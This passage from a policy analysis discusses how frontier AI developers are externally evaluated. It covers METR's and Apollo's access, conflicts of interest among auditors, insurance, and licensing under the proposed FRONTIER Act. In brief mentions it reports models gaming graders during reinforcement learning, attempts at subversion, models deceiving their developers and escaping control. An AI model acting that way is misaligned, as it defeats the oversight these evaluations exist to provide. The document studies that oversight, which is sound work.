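Anthropic's critics complain more about the number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives the evaluators a lot to read. Suppose a company produces 600 safety-relevant documents a week, and each takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 300 hours, but six people have only about 240 working hours a week between them, and they also have to design tests.

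The job is manageable if the six read a random tenth of the documents, which takes them 30 hours a week and gives them a fair picture of what is common. They will probably miss a problem that appears in only two or three documents. Krell means this when he calls the unexamined remainder of such audits "sampling error dressed up as assurance", though he would still rather have the arrangement than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

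SE Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would treat ties like these as conflicts. METR has rejected Anthropic's arguments before, which is some evidence that its staff can put friendships aside, though people may find it harder to criticise colleagues they now see every day.

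### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI took the whole assessment to mean "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, who called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae, Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its transcripts and monitors, that they have contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

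The two statements are compatible, because one reinforcement learning run, however large, is one part of one model's training and may also be only the beginning. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so the public can't tell how far apart the two sides are.

Looking for bad incentives in the largest run first is defensible on technical grounds, because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users have asked for, or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. But examining that run mainly helps to assess the first of Apollo's four claims, that training didn't reward subversion, and only for that run. It can't establish that no model attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it, because most of the evidence for that is in the records of internal use. Nightingale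 wrote in a memo that the access is "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", and expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

In its announcement, OpenAI promised "models and training checkpoints", and the plural favours Apollo's reading. But OpenAI also wrote "selected", which lets it choose which ones to provide. Under OpenAI's own principles, the two sides should agree on scope before testing, and this dispute suggests they agreed on wording that each understood differently. Delay probably hurts Apollo more, because if the four months have already started, a month of talks would use up a quarter of the pilot.

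### The three dismissals

Before it announced the agreements, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. After the announcement, Korbak wrote that the September pledge was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

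OpenAI responds to the charge of retreat by saying that this is a first phase and that the access is already deep and will grow. NPR's report doesn't give the company's reason for the dismissals. The three voiced these fears after losing their jobs, so the timing doesn't show why they were dismissed. A dismissed employee may also have a grievance, but the main point doesn't depend on Korbak's account, because Transluce, which has just agreed to work with OpenAI, says the same about its own access.

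Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect the evaluations. OpenAI's remaining staff know that a colleague who dealt closely with outside investigators is gone, and that their formal conversations are on record under Apollo's rules, so some of them will probably say less. It would help if OpenAI promised that interviews are private and that nobody will suffer for giving one, and OpenAI would lose little by doing so if it has nothing to hide.

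### What the developer still decides

Both companies decide which evaluators to admit and whether to keep them. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. The permitted grounds for screening are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cooling-off periods and for disclosure periods around publication. These could be ordinary precautions or real obstacles, depending on how OpenAI uses them.

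Readers can learn about some uses of this discretion. If OpenAI won't attest to what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. If OpenAI denies Transluce access to a model, Transluce will publish the denial. If Anthropic redacts too much, METR can object. The developer can still refuse, but readers can take that into account.

Evaluators can't report being refused something they didn't know to ask for. Suppose OpenAI has five internal models, one of which behaves badly, and gives an evaluator three. If it picks them at random, the evaluator gets the bad one 60% of the time. If the person choosing knows which one it is and wants to avoid trouble, the evaluator never gets it, and nothing in the report looks wrong. A list of approved employees has the same problem. OpenAI could fix much of this by giving evaluators complete lists of its models and safety staff and letting them choose,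 which would reveal few secrets.

METR is better placed at Anthropic, because it can search internal systems itself and staff can bring it information it didn't ask for. But Anthropic uses its own risk assessment teams' access as the benchmark for METR's. If another part of the company keeps something from those teams, deliberately or because nobody thought to mention it, METR probably won't see it either.

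## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose every evaluator in the 2026 agreements, and Anthropic pays at least one of them. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic is funding work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might wonder whether it would lose future business.

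Suppose the auditor cares only about money. It will report an unwelcome finding only if the chance that someone exposes a cover-up, times the loss that would follow, exceeds the value of the client's future business. If the client will bring in $10 million in future fees and the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss has to exceed $200 million. Most AI evaluators don't have that much to lose. One worth $50 million would keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above 20%.

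Real evaluators care about more than money, and many chose the work because they worry about AI. But the condition is still useful because it shows what a reform can do: make the client's future business worth less to the evaluator, make exposure more likely, or increase the penalty.

Who chooses the evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If somebody else picks the evaluator, the developer has a 20% chance of getting a wrong pass. If the developer can hear a preliminary opinion from all five and then hire the one it likes best, that chance rises to about 67%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

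### Enron, Wirecard and the credit raters

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the standard example of an auditor with too much money at stake. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud.

Andersen as a whole had more to lose by staying quiet about Enron than by speaking up. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, out of yearly revenue of about $9 billion, and the scandal destroyed the firm in 2002. But losing Enron could have ended the careers of the partners who handled its account, while the firm's other partners would bear most of the damage from a scandal. So a valuable reputation may not keep an evaluator honest if the people writing the report have little stake in it. One partial remedy is to make lead auditors sign their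 findings, which Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. KPMG, a rival firm hired for a special audit, reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify much of the business. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of the most important companies. The case shows that a second firm can find what the first one missed, and that the official penalty for missing it can be small. It doesn't prove that fees influenced EY, which may have been careless or deceived.

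Credit ratings give more systematic evidence, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the condition predicts. A second study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

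These studies can't fully separate the effect of fees from other differences between the agencies or teams, but New York's attorney general took the problem seriously enough to get the agencies to charge upfront for their ratings in 2008. A rater that gets paid only when the client likes the result is in the position of the five evaluators above. An AI evaluator could guard against this by announcing each job before it starts, so that people would notice if no report followed.

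### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

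Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, and at that price some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

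1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

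Because of the first two parts, a lenient report no longer won future business. Rechecking made false readings more likely to be exposed, and accuracy pay added a small but reliable penalty for them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The rechecks found that 59% exceeded the limit.

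| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that rechecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reporting fell by about 80% but didn't disappear, since auditors under the new system still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit.

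Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. So the new system didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, and nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. A reading of more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnection of utilities over 70% of the time, whereas plants slightly over the limit rarely faced either.

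The result for pollution is less secure than the one for reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

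The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that pay had an effect of its own. But the researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor who gets a higher fee and faces no rechecks can keep the money or share it with the plant. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

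### From factories to AI developers

I would expect much smaller gains in AI.

One reason is that the Gujarat auditors often made up numbers. Nobody has accused METR or Apollo Research of that, so there is less false reporting to remove.

AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions. An engineering college can measure the same chimney again ten days later and compare the two readings. A second AI team could rerun a set of hacking puzzles in much the same way, but two honest teams might disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate. If pay depended on agreement with the second team, an evaluator would lose money for correctly identifying something subtle that the second team missed.

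Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of audit firms could all do the same job. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they specialise, so biosecurity experts might be randomly assigned to look for deception. Learning how a developer works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's business.

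Truthful reports reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. Developers mostly risk embarrassment from an AI evaluator's report, so even making reports much more honest might change their behaviour less than it changed the plants'.

Concern for reputation may make it easier to keep evaluators honest in AI. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms. Everyone in AI safety would also hear about an evaluator that hid a serious finding. But they add that in recent American history, reputation hasn't been enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets. Their finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same auditors report differently when the client no longer chooses and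 pays them.

### How AI evaluators get their money

METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AISI is among its funders. In six months of 2026 it received $71 million in commitments, more than five times the $13.6 million that CNBC reports it received in all of 2024. METR also uses a significant amount of free computing from AI companies. It could probably afford to pay for public models, but it cannot buy access to unreleased ones.

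Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a proper income, as they do in established industries. Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These are good rules, but they don't remove the incentive to please a company in order to win its next contract.

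Investors have begun to fund commercial evaluators. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Faculty has a large parent company, Accenture, so losing Anthropic's fee wouldn't threaten its survival. But Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses, which is uncomfortably similar to Andersen's consulting work for Enron.

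Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues put AISI's budget at £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff, and say its American counterpart has far less. A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, though the ministers who oversee it may have reasons to please or punish a developer.

As a rule of thumb, financial auditors consider dependence on a client a concern once that client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and at least ten to avoid exceeding 10%. There are hardly that many frontier developers in the world, and they are unlikely to all hire the same evaluator. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or evaluators that also do other work.

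### Shares, jobs and access

Many of the people best qualified to evaluate a frontier developer used to work for one and own some of its shares. An evaluator who still holds $3 million of a company's stock would lose $60,000 if their critical report lowered the share price by 2%. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. Former employees of private companies have found it hard to sell their shares at short notice, though Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually make this easier for its former employees.

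Past and future jobs can create a similar conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be agreeable, and one who recently left may be reviewing a friend's work. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with regulators who move to companies they once oversaw. Banning fees doesn't help, because the conflict can exist even if the developer pays the evaluator nothing during the evaluation.

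METR's biggest conflict of interest is probably its need for access. In its joint report on four developers, METR admitted that its need for good relationships had affected its judgement, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. But customers need these comparisons to reward the safer developer. "Future business" in the condition at the start of this section should therefore include future access, which an evaluator can lose even if it has never charged the developer.

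### Separating the evaluator from the client

The proposed remedies address different conflicts.

| Remedy | Fees | Access | Shares and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund or levy | Much less pressure | Little change | No change |
| Assignment by a third party | Less pressure, especially with pooled pay | Less pressure, if the developer can't refuse | No change |
| Cooling-off periods and limits on shares | No change | No change | Less pressure |
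| Philanthropy | No fees from developers | No change | No change |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer can pay instead | Less pressure, because the developer needs cover | No change |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, to a pooled fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could no longer respond by hiring a different evaluator.

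The main objection to a pooled fund is that the developers would still be paying, only together. Suppose five companies give $30 million each. If one leaves in protest, the fund loses a fifth of its income but can survive. If all five dislike the same kind of evaluation, such as one that inspects their training data, the fund's managers will know that the fund could lose all its income if they pay for it. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it needs a law.

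**Assignment by a third party** directly addresses shopping for evaluators. The difficulty is finding an evaluator with the right skills, so a fund could pick at random from a shortlist of competent organisations. Developers would need some right to object, for instance on security grounds, but they could abuse it to remove the toughest candidates. The fund could limit this by publishing each objection. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period. If it takes six months to learn how a developer works, an evaluator would spend half of a one-year term learning, but only a sixth of a three-year term.

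These two remedies would work best together, with some rechecking, as in Gujarat. If close oversight cost $5 million a year per developer, overseeing five developers and having a second team repeat a random fifth of the work would cost about $30 million a year. Even the lowest contributions that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would bring in $50 million. Developers could start this voluntarily. Anthropic, which already favours pooled funding in the long term, could give a fund the money it now pays Faculty and let the fund choose the evaluator.

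**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move between a developer and an evaluator. But few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. If a third of 300 suitable people had recently worked for a developer, a strict rule would exclude 100 of them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors but not lead an audit. That seems sensible, because a recent employee could help find the logs without writing the audit's conclusions.

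**Philanthropy** has worked better than its critics expected. Koivula and Tlaie called it unpredictable and insufficient in July 2025, but METR's fundraising since then makes "insufficient" less convincing, at least in its own case. Philanthropy is still unpredictable because donors can lose interest. Donors may also own shares in AI companies, and they decide which dangers get attention. An evaluator that depends on donors who fear a catastrophe may find it awkward to report that a model is fairly safe.

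Brundage and colleagues think payment of evaluators by regulators or insurers deserves special attention, but they don't recommend any particular way of paying evaluators because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

### Could insurers hire the evaluators?

Licensing evaluators wouldn't by itself end the conflict of interest, because developers would typically still choose and pay them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes this objection and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Every frontier developer would have to buy cover, and insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement of how safe each developer is.

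Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion, believes there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all, and charges $12 million a year. If the true chance is 3%, the insurer will lose an average of $18 million a year. It therefore has good reason to hire an evaluator who will find the problem and to drop one who writes flattering reports. A developer could look for an insurer that asks fewer questions, but that insurer would bear the losses if it underestimated the risk. An insurer can also refuse cover if the developer denies its evaluators access, which gives the evaluators a kind of leverage that METR has never had.

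Supporters of the idea cite fire insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. LawAI explains that an insurer might care more about prevention than its customers do because a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from that protection while the homeowner doesn't. Trout and Dattani are affiliated with a company that insures AI risks, so they stand to gain if the idea catches on, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

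Frontier AI is much harder to insure than houses. Insurers have no long record of losses, so they can't easily tell a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance, although the fair premium for the first is ten times higher. Losses could also happen together, because a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers in the same week, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly independent.

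Insurers seem to agree that they aren't ready. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Some insurers sell AI cover, but for small harms. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a policy for small and medium businesses from Munich Re's HSB division, with examples that include water damage caused by a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance.

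CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies lack of information as the most basic problem, because insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether the promised safeguards exist. The proposal is therefore somewhat circular, since insurance is supposed to produce trustworthy evaluations, but insurers need them before they will offer insurance. A legal requirement might solve this by creating demand for both. It might also amount to a ban, if developers can't buy the required cover. Cyber insurance isn't an encouraging precedent, since CSIS says it took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers make their customers safer.

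Liability insurance also covers only what a developer would legally owe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that developers' liability is quite narrow under current American law, because victims have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in frontier AI are well established, so without a stricter liability law, an insurer could correctly decide that a dangerous developer was cheap to cover.

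Even with a stricter law, insurers would care too little about the largest disasters, for the same reason developers do. A policy with a $1 billion limit costs the insurer the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. Removing the limit wouldn't help much, because no insurer could pay $1 trillion.

There are two proposals for covering larger losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that a developer could issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money as collateral and receive regular payments in return, but would lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurred. They would want honest evaluations for the same reason an insurer does. However, the cover could never exceed what they had put in, and someone would have to define the disaster in advance.

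Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory disaster insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, and recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is much easier to measure than danger, but if it were the only factor, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same size of run. To charge the careless developer more, the programme would need trustworthy evaluators.

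Insurers might also keep their findings private. An insurer needs an accurate report to set its price, but it gains nothing by publishing the report, and the developer would probably prefer that it didn't. The public might then learn only that the developer had been able to buy insurance. A law that required insurance would have to require publication as well.

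## Should governments license the evaluators or do the testing themselves?

A compulsory levy, assigned evaluators and mandatory insurance would all need a law that specifies who is qualified to judge a frontier developer. The government could license private organisations as evaluators, test the models itself, or leave testing to private evaluators and create a board to inspect them.

### Three designs

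Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, is among the best-known advocates of licensing. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments choose the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the scheme voluntary and offers certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensing to lawmakers, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so the law should set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. (Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wrote the essay about AI labs grading their own homework with Hadfield.)

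Licensed bodies can pay salaries closer to the industry's, rewrite a test in a week and examine several developers at once. Licensing would also prevent any single official or firm from being able to approve or stop every model. But private organisations would help decide how much danger the public has to accept, while competing for business from the companies they judge.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants the government to review AI models itself. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require classified knowledge.

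Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Before releasing a powerful model, or a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give access to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codebreaking and electronic spying. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

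If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model without a review, so a staff shortage would weaken the safeguard. If developers submitted 30 models a year and the NSA had the staff to review only 20, the other ten would reach the public unreviewed. The reviews would also cover only help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model that deceives its own developer could pass.

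Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, would go further. Under her framework, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate and renew that approval every ten years. That would give elected politicians the final decision, but it would also let a majority in Congress threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

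The third design would copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. America's listed companies still hire private firms to audit them, but the firms have to register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Brundage and colleagues include a similar oversight body in their higher assurance levels.

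An AI board of this kind would need far fewer specialists than an agency that tested every model. If private teams produced ten assessments a year, the board could thoroughly redo two without announcing in advance which ones. However, its inspectors would need an agreed standard to inspect against. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

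| | Licensed private evaluators | State agency | Private evaluators under a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can compete for the industry's staff | Has classified knowledge, but struggles to match industry pay | Specialists test, and the board needs enough of them to recheck |
| Speed | Several can work at once | Every developer waits in the same queue | The board inspects afterwards, so it delays nobody |
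| Legitimacy | Private bodies judge a public risk | Officials answer to elected politicians | Private judgement, with public review |
| Concentration of power | Low, though developers can favour the lenient | High | Low, unless the board bars evaluators unfairly |

A country could combine these designs. Government testers are hard to replace where the danger involves classified knowledge. Private teams are better suited to long investigations inside a company, like METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, partly because few companies would want officials reading their internal messages for months.

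### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for licensing is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
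| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A developer moves out of the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, which leaves a gap. A company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and used it only for its own research, selling nothing, would stay in that tier and need no auditor. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

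The bill also forbids developers from making knowingly false or misleading statements in the reports they publish with new models. It exempts a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer couldn't rely on sincerity alone.

The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Its review also covers models that only the developer's staff use. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as far as the work reasonably requires, and the verifier must report any material limits. This is considerably more access than OpenAI's evaluators obtained by agreement.

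"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious wrongdoing without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

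A model might have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people, while its use in medicine saves 50 lives a year. Its expected toll is ten deaths a year, so it could meet the bill's standard. But its risk would be a thousand times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which is a one-in-ten-million chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths.

A public standard that weighs benefits against risks is reasonable for a technology that might cure diseases, but it is so loose that it leaves most of the decision to the private body that applies it. One honest verifier could put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the developer will usually supply the estimates of how useful its model is.

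### Winning and losing a licence

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would recommend fixes and check them. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules and decide who qualifies. The developer would still pick its verifier from the licensed organisations.

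The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was misleading, if the verifier lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing, but it could also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

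The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles the rechecks that kept auditors honest in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require any, so a busy or friendly official might never order one.

After a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. Verifiers need some protection, because a single claim over a billion-dollar attack would bankrupt any of today's specialist evaluators. But under this rule, a merely careless verifier would risk little more than losing its licence.

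### When the verifier objects

Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. The Under Secretary and the developer get the report at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it by hiring another verifier. By 15 March the developer has to tell the verifier what it will do, and about a week later the verifier says whether it thinks that is enough. By 31 March the developer has to send the Under Secretary a summary and publish the original report with redactions.

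This procedure doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model on 2 March. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, although regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of excessive redactions, but the bill doesn't give the verifier that right.

The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use when a risk is "imminent", and a verifier that finds such a risk has to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

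The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so a government lawyer could argue that any such risk a model poses today is imminent. A developer's lawyer would reply that "imminent" must require something more. The difference is too large to leave to a court, because the government's reading would let the Secretary suspend a model over a poor safety report, while the developer's would allow it only in an emergency.

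The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but could go to court before a final order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new written finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

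### American government testing since June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the tests as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity.

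Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

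The episode shows that the government can take a model off the market, in this case for 19 days. No private evaluator has that power, though one like METR can publish a critical report. The government has published little about how it decides when to use this power. In early November, it was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

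Without a published procedure, outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal was a sensible precaution, a mistake or something worse. Months earlier, Anthropic had fought the same government in court over military use of its models. The two events may be unrelated, but a developer that suspects a connection will be more reluctant to show officials a model's faults. And if the public can't see the government's reasons, it has to trust the government much as it would otherwise have to trust the company.

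The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the reason in June, the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order under the Act, send Congress a copy within three days and defend it at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. The public might still have learned little, because the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, not provisional ones. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign country, might be able to avoid the procedure.

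The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body that found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, also has a weak legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that the executive branch set it up without formal authorisation from Congress, and that the commerce secretary has already renamed it once. A draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have authorised the centre and $100 million a year for it. Until Congress passes a similar bill, a future administration can shrink or abolish the centre much more easily than it could a body created by law.

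### The laws already in force

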